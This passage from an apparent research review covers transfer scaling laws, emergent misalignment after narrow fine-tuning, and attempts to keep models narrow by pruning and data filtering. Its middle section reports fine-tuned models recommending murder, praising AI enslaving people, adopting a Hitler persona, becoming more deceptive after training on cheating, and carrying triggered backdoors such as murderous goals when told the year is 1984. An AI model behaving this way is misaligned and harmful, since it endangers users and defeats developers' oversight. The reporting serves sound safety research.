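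A small gap doesn't always mean that two domains are similar. Barnett expected a large gap for the cat genome, since a genome is nothing like English, but the gap was small. He suggests that this was because the model could find few patterns in the genome to learn, which would also explain the high unavoidable loss. A list of random digits would have a small gap for the same reason. Another reason to doubt that the gap measures similarity is that the Enron emails had a larger gap than the genome, even though they were in the pretraining data.

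The fit can also fail to separate the gap, *G*, from the unavoidable loss, *E*. For mathematics papers, β is only 0.059, so *f*^(−β) falls from 0.87 to 0.66 over the whole range of fine-tuning data. Because it changes so little, a larger *G* with a smaller *E* would predict similar losses. Barnett thinks the gap may shrink as models grow, but he had to drop model size from the study because of the cost.

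### Specialising models of different sizes

If larger models transfer more from broad pretraining, they might benefit less from specialised data. Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) began with a similar hypothesis in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, reasoning that a large model could learn a specialism and general knowledge together. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Portuguese web pages. One version of each model was trained on 58 billion tokens of general text, and another on the 8.4 billion tokens a classifier had identified as legal. Both versions used the same total computation, so the legal version was trained on its data seven times.

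The researchers tested the models on Brazilian bar examinations and measured the probability they gave to the correct answers. The legal version did better at every size, and larger models reached their best performance sooner. With 1.5 billion parameters, the legal version peaked after 33.6 billion tokens and the general version needed 1.6 times as many. With 14 billion parameters, the figures were 12.6 billion tokens and 4.3 times as many.

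These figures imply that the general version peaked after about 54 billion tokens at both sizes, so the ratio changed only because the legal version peaked earlier at the larger size. The larger legal model may have learned more efficiently from legal text. It may instead have begun to memorise repeated text sooner, since it peaked after only one and a half passes through the legal data, compared with four for the smaller model. The legal version's lead in the bar examinations did not clearly grow with size either.

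Specialising also did less damage to larger models. On tests of general knowledge in English, the legal versions increasingly outperformed the general versions as size grew, probably because they reached their best legal performance after fewer training steps. On new Portuguese examinations in other subjects, however, the general versions did better. The legal training was therefore a more efficient way to learn law, but not a better way to learn other subjects. Malaquias Junior and colleagues tested only four model sizes, so they don't claim that the pattern holds generally.

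Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, studied when to specialise. They divided web text into 16 groups by subject, trained one model on all of it, then made 16 copies and trained each on one group. A shared training token can help all 16 subjects, while a specialised token helps only one. Splitting the model is therefore worthwhile once a specialised token reduces the loss on its own subject more than 16 times as much as a shared token does.

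Larger models needed more shared training before this happened. One explanation is that a larger model can learn from many subjects for longer before they compete for its capacity. Seto and colleagues calculated these splitting points from a law fitted to models with 100 million to 2.7 billion parameters, using the loss on one of the 16 subjects. A version fitted only to models with up to 1.3 billion parameters predicted the losses of the 2.7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.012.

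At 1.3 billion parameters, training separate specialists from random weights worked much worse than either sharing training throughout or splitting after some shared training. At 125 million parameters, having no shared stage worked best. This difference is consistent with larger models benefiting more from shared training, but the small models had also seen far more data for their size. The researchers attribute the small models' result to this data, which was far more than they needed.

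Shared training can help even when two domains have no facts in common. Seto and colleagues trained a very small model to memorise two phone books, each with 80,000 invented entries. When training time was short, accuracy was highest if the model spent 20% to 40% of that time on both books before splitting, even if the books had no entries in common. In that case, the books shared only a format and the task of linking names to numbers, so learning these probably explains the benefit.

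### Transfer between human languages

Languages offer a simpler test of size, because researchers can add them one at a time. Adding a language can help if it shares words or grammar with the others, or do harm by taking up capacity. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure transfer between two languages, they compared a model trained on the target language alone with one trained equally on both:

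score = (2*d* − *b*) / *d*

where *d* is the number of tokens the first model used (42 billion) and *b* is the number the second model needed, in both languages together, to reach the same loss. If it needed 84 billion, it had seen just as much of the target language as the first model, so the score is 0. If it needed 63 billion, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the added language got in the way.

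Pairs of languages that share a script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for other pairs, so adding a language usually did some harm. The researchers measured 80 of these pairs directly and estimated the rest. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese did help each other, and English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 targets. All these scores are for models with 2 billion parameters.

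In another set of experiments, the researchers varied the number of languages, *K*, along with the size of the model and the amount of data:

loss = *E* + *A* × *K*^0.11 / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^(−0.04) / *D*^β

Here *D* is the number of tokens in each language. The second term, which represents limited capacity, grows by about 16% with four times as many languages, since 4^0.11 is 1.16, but a larger *N* can offset this. The third term shrinks by about 5%, which is the benefit of transfer between languages. To serve four times as many languages without doing worse in any of them, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data in total, or 32% less per language.

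So adding languages harms a larger model's performance less. But the term for positive transfer doesn't include *N*, so this law doesn't predict that languages help each other more as models grow. Under the law, the whole advantage of size comes from extra capacity. The researchers chose this form partly because it was easy to interpret, and a law that allowed transfer to depend on size might fit just as well. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) likewise reports that a single formula based on the total transfer between languages fits models with 50 million to 1.46 billion parameters.

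### Less data, no data or more domains

People who say that transfer grows with model size may mean that larger models need less data from the target domain, that they improve more without any such data, or that their training transfers to more domains.

The best-supported claim is that larger models need less target data. Under the scaling law for Python, a pretrained model with ten times as many parameters would need about 1/130 as much Python to have the same effective data transferred, since 10^(0.38/0.18) is about 130. Hernandez and colleagues round this to 100. The image experiments and the longer-lasting advantage of pretraining in human languages also support this claim. But the precise estimate comes from one target domain and applies only when target data is scarce.

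There is less evidence that larger models gain more without any target data. Hernandez and colleagues used their law to estimate how much Python data text training would be equivalent to for a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, before any fine-tuning. They set *D*_F to a single character because the formula gives zero if there is no Python. The estimate was 370 million characters, and 300 characters of examples would multiply it by 2.8. They call this speculative because the model is about 100 times larger than the largest they tested and the dataset is 100,000 times smaller than their smallest.

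*LiveCLKTBench* (2025) provides some direct evidence. It measures how well language models transfer factual knowledge about films, sport and music from one language to another. Larger models did better in every model family tested, though the gains shrank as size increased. The gains were clearest for films and sport, while small models already scored high on music. All the models were already multilingual, so the benchmark did not test transfer to an unfamiliar language.

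The least-tested claim is that more domains benefit as models grow. In their survey, Sengupta and colleagues describe work by Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) in which different types of data, such as text and images, competed for capacity in small models but helped each other in larger ones. If the same happened between subjects, making models larger could turn negative transfer into positive transfer. The survey also reports an exception, in which enlarging the image-processing part of a model that reads both images and text sometimes made the model worse.

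*Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) found a similar change when worked examples from one domain were put in the prompt for a problem in another. The examples often made models with 3 billion to 7 billion parameters perform worse, while models with 12 billion to 32 billion usually improved as they received more examples. This shows that larger models are better at using an analogy in the prompt, but because the examples did not change the models' weights, it does not show that training on one domain improves them in another.

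Researchers could test the claim directly with the pre-specified comparison of ten domains proposed earlier. They would run it on models of several sizes and count how many pairs improved at each size.

None of these laws shows that a narrow model becomes general as it grows. Most of the experiments began with models pretrained on broad data, so they measure how well general training prepares a model for a specialism, not how much specialised training helps in other domains. Most also measured loss, which can fall when a model learns a domain's vocabulary or format without getting better at solving problems there. Finding a law for transfer from narrow training would require training models of different sizes from random weights on one domain, such as Python with its English comments removed, and then fine-tuning them on small amounts of data from other domains. If these models needed less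 of that data than untrained models of the same size, and the advantage increased with size, that would be evidence that narrow training becomes more general as models grow.

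## Can narrow fine-tuning change behaviour everywhere?

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated conversations. For example, models that learned to write insecure code also began to recommend crimes and claim that AI should enslave people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with human values or with what its developers intended.

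The effect is a change in disposition rather than capability. In their published replies to *Nature*'s referees, Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect, report no noticeable loss of skill or knowledge in their models. Even so, narrow training changed the models' behaviour outside the trained task, and a developer who tested only that task would miss the change.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

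In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each request was paired with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for agreement with human values. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did about 20% of the time. In one answer, it suggested that a user who was tired of her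 husband should hire a hitman.

Three control groups of models help narrow down the cause. One was trained on secure code, one to comply with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it, for instance for a lesson on security. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. The flawed code can't be the whole cause, because the third group learned from it too. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the answers, since giving someone flawed code without warning looks malicious when they haven't asked for it.

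One referee objected that this explanation treats the model too much like a person. A request for a security lesson might instead provide a harmless context that outweighs everything else. The control is compatible with both explanations. The referee also thought the effect unsurprising. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so narrow training might switch off refusals everywhere. This objection is weaker, because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. The models trained to comply with such requests did comply, but didn't become malicious in ordinary conversation.

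Safety training doesn't seem to be necessary for the effect either. Betley and colleagues found it in a base model, but the model answered everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task. This made it harder to distinguish misalignment from ordinary insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

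### Are stronger models affected more?

Among OpenAI's models, the stronger ones were affected more. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini gave almost none and GPT-3.5 very few, according to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In their replies to the referees, Betley and colleagues cite a similar difference found by Chua and colleagues (2025), who trained models on harmful advice about medicine, law and security. GPT-4.1 gave 48%, 40% and 51% misaligned answers, while the open model Qwen3-32B gave 18%, 5% and 14%. They also cite Turner and colleagues (2025), who found that misaligned answers became more common with model size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma.

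Betley and colleagues think stronger models are better at inferring the malicious intent behind the examples. But small models can also be strongly affected. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Its 44 test questions included many that were closer to the training data than the original eight, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Size seems to strengthen the effect, but the choice of data and questions may matter as much.

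In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. They also warn that the usual tests can confuse misalignment with a loss of ability. For example, a model might give dangerous medical advice because it has become worse at medicine.

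Most of these experiments used deliberately wrong answers written by another language model. When Wang and colleagues used mistakes from human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Training a model on real programming tasks in which it had cheated made it more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the original effect but found that superficial features of the data mattered a great deal. A model retrained on good financial advice seemed to resist a second round of training on bad advice, but this resistance disappeared once the good answers were about as long as the bad ones.

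### Old bird names and other harmless data

Harmless training data can also have broad effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to call birds by names that were common in the 19th century but are no longer used. The model then often behaved as if it were living in that century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states. Training on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made a model behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

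Another model, fine-tuned to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, also began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Its features related to Israel in general became more active, but its features related to Israeli food did not. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on individually harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. The model took on Hitler's character and became broadly misaligned.

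Some changes, called backdoors, appeared only in response to a trigger. One model learned the benevolent goals of the robot in the later *Terminator* films. When told in the prompt that it was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the robot's murderous goals from that film, although its fine-tuning data included neither the date nor those goals. It must have drawn on information about the films from its pretraining.

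The team repeated some of these experiments on open models, so the results aren't unique to GPT-4.1. But the experiments cover a small number of chosen cases, and the researchers have no general method for predicting how fine-tuning on a new dataset will change a model's behaviour.

### Why a general change may be easier to learn

Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the bird experiment by comparing the characters that the model could adopt:

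*P*(character | examples) ∝ *P*(examples | character) × *P*(character)

The last term is how readily the model would adopt the character before seeing any examples. Suppose a 19th-century speaker would give an old bird name half the time, and a modern assistant would give one 1% of the time. A third character speaks like someone from the 19th century only when the subject is birds. With invented starting probabilities, three old names are enough to change which character is most likely.

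| Character | Before | After three old names |
|---|---|---|
| Modern assistant | 0.9999 | 0.07 |
| 19th-century speaker | 0.0001 | 0.92 |
| 19th-century speaker on birds only | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

The last two characters fit the examples equally well, so adding more bird names would not favour either one. The general one ends up more probable only because it was 100 times as probable at the start. That difference seems plausible, because the pretraining data contains many 19th-century speakers and probably none who are modern except when they talk about birds. Fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation, and the researchers offer the explanation as after-the-fact speculation.

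Turner, Soligo and their colleagues have found more direct evidence. According to Betley, Cocola and colleagues, Turner's team trained models on harmful medical advice and found that a change confined to medicine had to alter the weights more than a general change to perform equally well on the training data. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that removing a direction from the activations reduced misaligned behaviour. If one direction affects answers on many subjects, a small change along it can fit the medical examples, while a confined change has to avoid or cancel its effects on other subjects.

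An invented model with two adjustable numbers shows how narrow fine-tuning could change behaviour everywhere. Changing *g* affects every subject, while changing *m* affects only medicine. Training requires *kg* + *m* = 1 for medical answers, where *k* is how strongly *g* affects answers, and answers on other subjects shift by *kg*. The smallest change to *g* and *m* that meets this requirement, measured as √(*g*² + *m*²), shifts the other answers by *k*²/(*k*² + 1).

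| Strength *k* | *g* | *m* | Size of change | Shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.9 |

A change confined to medicine has a size of 1 in every row, so it is never the smallest. The behaviour spreads more when the general direction is stronger.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for such directions in GPT-4o. They found ten features that strongly influenced misalignment, and called the most influential one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The label is an interpretation, but these interventions show that the feature affects behaviour. Misalignment also emerged when they trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward carries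 much less information than a written example, so they suggest that the model already had a representation of the broad character. Emergent misalignment would then be a form of elicitation, in which training brings out an existing disposition instead of an existing skill.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested the role of personas by changing the text before each prompt, which can give the model a different persona. When the researchers made a persona's internal representation more similar to the default persona's, the effects of later fine-tuning under that persona spread more widely. This supports the explanation that personas influence how far the effects spread, because the researchers changed the similarity directly instead of only observing it.

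### The spread is wider across subjects than across tasks

The effect of narrow fine-tuning often depends on what the user asks the model to do, which suggests that it doesn't change the model's whole character. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained models on harmful answers from one combination at a time and tested them on all 12. Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another but was usually strongest when the task stayed the same. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, perhaps because both can involve telling the user what to do. Earlier studies had mostly varied the subject and kept to advice or open-ended questions, which may have made the spread look more general than it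 is.

Some tasks also leave less room for harm. For example, a summary of a mathematics passage can hardly be malicious and still make sense. The table gives rates of misaligned answers from a related experiment, in which copies of Qwen3-14B learned to imitate a model trained on one kind of harmful answer.

| Harmful training of the imitated model | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Financial tutoring | Sports summaries |
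|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 74.8% | 45.2% | 25.8% |
| Sports summaries | 8.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% | 24.5% |

The low rate on sports summaries in the first row is probably due to the limited room for harm in that task rather than weak transfer from medical tutoring, since training directly on harmful sports summaries produced a slightly lower rate. Limited room for harm can't explain the second row, where training on harmful summaries had little effect on tutoring. The task therefore does limit the spread, but more from summaries to tutoring than from tutoring to summaries.

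The form of the question also affects how much misalignment appears. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in a code format. The same request brought out misalignment in weaker models that had seemed unaffected. A model trained on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, misbehaved most when the question resembled those sequences. These results suggest that fine-tuning creates a general tendency that grows stronger the more a new situation resembles the training, rather than a single character that appears everywhere.

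### Models with no human characters to draw on

When a protein model or an Othello network is trained from scratch, its data contains no human writing, so it has no villains or 19th-century speakers to imitate. Further training on a few protein families might still change a protein model's predictions for other families, but it couldn't produce malice. If the general direction is strong because of pretraining on human characters, behaviour learned in fine-tuning should also spread less in such models.

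In the closest test, Askin and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from random weights on artificial sequences of symbols, with several subjects and tasks. Every task had two valid kinds of answer, such as the first or last item in a sequence. They first trained the model to give one kind everywhere, then trained it to give the other kind for a single combination of subject and task. Its preference also changed on other subjects, again more strongly when the task stayed the same. For the easiest task, the second kind of answer became 15 to 18 percentage points more common on other subjects.

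Some spread is therefore possible without human characters. The spread was greater for tasks the model had learned well, and Askin and colleagues suggest that the model performs such tasks with computations many subjects share. But their model had practised every combination during pretraining, so it was broad within its artificial world. A network trained from scratch on a single task would have fewer behaviours to change.

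Chess networks fall in between, because they learn from human games and seem to represent differences in skill. Researchers could fine-tune one on weak players' openings and test it on endgames it had previously played well. If it made more mistakes there than a copy fine-tuned on strong players' openings, narrow training would have changed its general behaviour, even though its training included no text about people.

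## Can a model be kept narrow?

Developers can make a model much weaker in a chosen subject by removing text about it before pretraining. Removing a skill from a trained model is less reliable, because different skills often use the same units. But the evidence for filtering concerns knowledge more than reasoning, and a model can learn part of a subject from small amounts of text that the filter misses.

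### Why developers might want a narrow model

The best models at mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history, recipes and medical diagnosis. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that even specialised models are usually general ones with further training. They argue that a small model without irrelevant knowledge would be cheaper to run and might be safer. A narrow system may lack dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, and researchers may find it easier to understand and check. Michaud and colleagues also suggest, citing a 2019 report by K. Eric Drexler, that a collection of narrow tools might leave people more firmly in control than one general system, because acting independently in the world takes many different skills.

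The safety argument assumes that limiting a model's training also limits its abilities. The argument could fail if a model acquires or keeps skills that its developers tried to exclude. Narrow training might also fail to produce the skill they want, in which case they would have to train a broad model.

### When the training data is too narrow

Michaud and colleagues used an artificial task based on parity to test whether a network sometimes needs broad data to learn a narrow skill. The parity of a group of bits (0s and 1s) is 1 if the group contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The network receives a string of control bits followed by task bits. Each control bit stands for a fixed set of positions among the task bits, which the network has to learn. If several control bits are on, the answer is the parity of the task bits at all their positions combined.

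For example, suppose the first control bit stands for positions 1 and 4, the second for positions 2 and 6, and the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1.

| Control bits | Positions that count | Values there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 2, 6 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

A network that can solve the two subtasks has little left to learn, because the combined answer is 1 whenever exactly one subtask's answer is 1.

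The main experiment had four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit stood for four positions, so the combined task depended on 16. The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four subtasks and the combined task. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the combined task, most with fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within 2 billion examples. The mixture worked better even though only a fifth of its examples were of the combined task.

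Parity is hard to learn directly because partial knowledge doesn't help. If the bits are random, someone who knows 15 of the 16 relevant values still has only an even chance of giving the right answer, so a network gets no reward in training for being nearly right. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks solved the four subtasks in their first hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) and combined the answers in the second. Networks with one hidden layer can't do this. Nineteen of 40 such networks still learned the combined task, though more slowly, and widening the layer didn't help. The simpler examples must therefore also help in some other way, which the researchers could not explain.

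They call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such a strong effect. In many domains narrow data is enough. Self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text, and Othello-GPT learned to make legal moves from lists of moves alone. The "broad" data in this experiment also consisted of the exact components of the skill the researchers wanted, so the result is a reason to include arithmetic when training a model for algebra, but not Roman history.

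### Cutting a broad network down

If a skill does require broad training, a developer could train a broad network and then prune it by deleting the parts the skill doesn't need, such as single units and their connections. Michaud and colleagues switched off each unit in turn, measured how much the loss on the wanted task changed, and deleted the units with the smallest effect. This would work perfectly if every skill had its own units.

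The researchers trained small networks on two families of parity tasks, A and B, each with three subtasks and a task combining all three. They then pruned the networks to try to keep A's combined task and remove B's. Afterwards they retrained the networks for 1,000 steps, too few to learn a combined task from scratch. As in the experiments on forgotten skills, any skill that returned must therefore have partly survived.

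After heavy pruning, the networks often regained the ability to solve family A's combined task, but they also regained some ability to solve family B's. This happened even when the researchers pruned as far as they could without permanently damaging performance on A. Some units mattered to both families. The results varied widely with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning permanently removed the ability to solve B's combined task.

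A sparsity penalty worked better. It adds a cost for every unit that the network uses:

total loss = loss on the wanted task + λ × Σ √(sum of the squares of a unit's weights)

The sum Σ runs over all the units, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose a task needs one weight of 3 and another of 4. The penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5 if both weights belong to the same unit, and 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to separate units. The network can therefore lower its loss by concentrating the wanted skill in a few units and shrinking the rest towards zero.

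The researchers trained a network on A's combined task for 10,000 steps with this penalty. They could then prune it more heavily, and the ability to do B's combined task did not return at any level of pruning. The penalty may not be the only cause, because 10,000 steps without any practice on B could cause forgetting anyway. The published comparison does not include a network trained for as long without the penalty.

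Michaud and colleagues also tried pruning on more realistic tasks. They pruned a network that recognised all ten handwritten digits into smaller ones that recognised only even digits. Pruning needed less data than training a small network from random weights. It also beat distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one's output probabilities. Among networks with fewer than 25 hidden units, only heavily pruned ones consistently reached 97% accuracy.

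For language models, the narrow task was predicting Python files. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B and retrained it on Python, trained new models from random weights, and distilled others from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given model size and amount of Python training data, pruning gave the lowest loss. This comparison is the most useful one for someone who already has a general model, but it favours pruning because it doesn't count Llama's original pretraining data, from which the pruned model kept some benefit. The researchers call the result tentative, partly because they didn't adjust the training settings for models of different sizes.

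Models pruned at random caught up with the carefully pruned ones after a moderate amount of retraining, so Llama probably doesn't have one set of units for Python and another for everything else. The sparsity penalty helped less than it had in the parity networks, and pruning without it, then retraining, seemed more efficient.

These results don't show that the pruned language models were narrow, because the researchers didn't test them or the digit networks outside their chosen tasks. A model pruned for Python might still have been able to answer many questions about Roman history. The researchers think the prospects for narrow models depend on what general ability consists of. If it is a large collection of separate mechanisms, developers should in principle be able to move the ones they need into a small model. If it comes from a single method that works in every domain, a narrow model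 as strong as a general one may be much harder to build.

### Removing a subject before pretraining

A developer can leave a skill out of training instead of removing it later. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep language models from learning medicine while preserving related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

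The study used a small language model as a classifier to mark the medical tokens in a large collection of educational web pages. The classifier used the words on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The study compared three kinds of filtering. Document filtering discards whole pages. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never receives them as input.

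The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model would need for the same loss on medical text

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The first figure is less certain than it looks because it seems to rely on extending the curve for unfiltered models beyond the range that the researchers measured. Training computation grows roughly with the square of model size when the amount of data grows in proportion, so the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's computation would therefore be smaller than any in the series. The large difference between the two methods is better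 supported than the 7,000-fold figure itself.

Token filtering was also more precise. In models with 521 million parameters, it could raise the loss on medical text as much as document filtering did while harming predictions of biology papers less. Document filtering has to keep or discard a whole page about farming even if only one sentence mentions disease.

The slowdown increased with model size, but the filtered models' loss on medical text still fell as they grew, so the increase doesn't mean that larger filtered models knew less medicine. Their loss fell more slowly than the unfiltered models' loss because it followed a power law with a smaller exponent. In the invented example below, the unfiltered loss is 5 × *C*^(−0.05) and the filtered loss is 5 × *C*^(−0.02), where *C* is the training computation.

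| Computation | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.97 | 4.56 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 3.15 | 4.16 | 251 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.51 | 3.79 | 3,981 |

The filtered model falls further behind but keeps getting better at predicting medical text. If these trends continue and models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, filtering would delay models from reaching that level but would not prevent it. Still, most developers may be unable to train a model that needs thousands of times as much computation.

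Rathi and Radford also gave the largest models ordinary tests, and the filtered ones scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Scores in other subjects hardly changed, though token filtering slightly lowered those in biology. The models also answered health questions in their own words, and another language model judged the answers from models trained with token filtering far less correct. The paper gives the reduction as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another. The smaller unfiltered models did too badly on such tests to serve as a comparison, so these results don't show whether the filtered models' scores would rise with size.

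Filtering also made the missing knowledge harder to restore than unlearning did. Unlearning takes an ordinary model and scrambles its internal representations of medicine after pretraining. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned both kinds of model on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The largest model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, and the largest with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. All of them could eventually learn medicine, so filtering protects an openly released model only against people who are unwilling or unable to retrain it for long enough.

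According to Rathi and Radford, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested document filtering on knowledge relevant to weapons, using a list of forbidden terms to filter the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model withstood harmful fine-tuning ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. But the protection failed when someone supplied the missing information in the prompt, while the later safeguards still worked.

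### Knowledge and reasoning

That failure suggests that filtering removed facts but not the model's ability to use them. Medical examinations depend heavily on facts that a model can't work out for itself. If a developer filters out every mention of a drug, for example, even a model that reasons well won't know its side effects.

Reasoning skills are harder to isolate because so many subjects use them. A model trained without mathematics textbooks could still practise working through cases in law, programming or detective stories. As described earlier, training on science gave one model most of the improvement in mathematics that training on mathematics did. That model had already read a great deal of mathematics, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer filtered out mathematics from the start. But it does cast doubt on whether removing a subject would remove the reasoning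 that the subject uses.

Rathi and Radford recognise this limit. Their classifier looks for tokens that contain medical knowledge, but an ideal filter would find the tokens that improve medical ability, some of which may not mention medicine. They also note that existing tests for this kind of work mostly measure knowledge. Nobody has shown a slowdown close to 7,000-fold for a reasoning skill.

### Learning from scraps

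Filters always miss something, and models can learn from surprisingly little data. In 2019, Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on English web pages, some of which contained short passages of French. One page included a remark followed by a short French sentence. Rathi and Radford recall that the model could produce basic French when the prompt contained suitable examples.

GPT-2 saw some French phrases in pages written mostly in English, so its French is not evidence of spillover from English alone. A filter that discarded French pages would have kept these pages, which shows that a page's main subject is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. This was part of the reason for filtering individual tokens, which could have removed the French phrases and left the English around them.

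Token filters make mistakes too. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they reversed some of its decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove anything that might be medical. This stricter filtering kept loss on medical text high in models with up to 521 million parameters, but it also removed useful text and made the models worse at other subjects.

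Larger pretrained models might learn more from each passage that a filter misses, since the scaling laws for transfer suggest that they usually need less data to learn a new domain. Rathi and Radford saw no sign of this up to 1.8 billion parameters, as the slowdown kept growing with model size. But they warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from a few missed examples or from information they find with a search tool.

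### Programming without computers

Filtering by date can also exclude a subject, because text written before a technology existed can't explain how to use it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text, which included books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, predates the first digital computers. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same design and amount of computation.

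Talkie did about as well as its twin on tests of basic language understanding and working with numbers, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the knowledge gap. The poor quality of scanned pages may explain part of the rest. This fits the view that restricting the training data limits what a model knows more than how well it handles language or numbers.

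Programming is a harder test. Levine and colleagues tested several pairs of old-text and modern models on Python problems, with a few other Python functions in the prompt as examples. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. This is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would solve a problem 63% of the time. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, but improved slowly with scale.

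All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places in the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that this reflects an understanding of inverse functions. That is plausible, because books from before 1931 discuss both arithmetic and ciphers. But with 100 attempts, a model that copied the example and made small random changes might also find the answer. The failed attempts would help settle this, since a model that understood the problem should choose the minus sign much more often than other changes.

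The old text contained some later material. Talkie could give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, which must have come from misdated documents or from modern introductions and footnotes. Some text about computers could have been included in the same way, but clearly not enough to make the model a competent programmer.

Later training can also teach a model things that its pretraining data left out. Levine and colleagues used modern language models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour. After reinforcement learning, a smaller version wrote in the style of modern list articles. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took a stricter approach with TypewriterLM, a model trained on text from before 1913. When they taught it to follow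 instructions, they limited the example answers to vocabulary from the historical documents. They also built a test of 2,344 events to check what the model knew and whether it remained ignorant of what happened after 1913.

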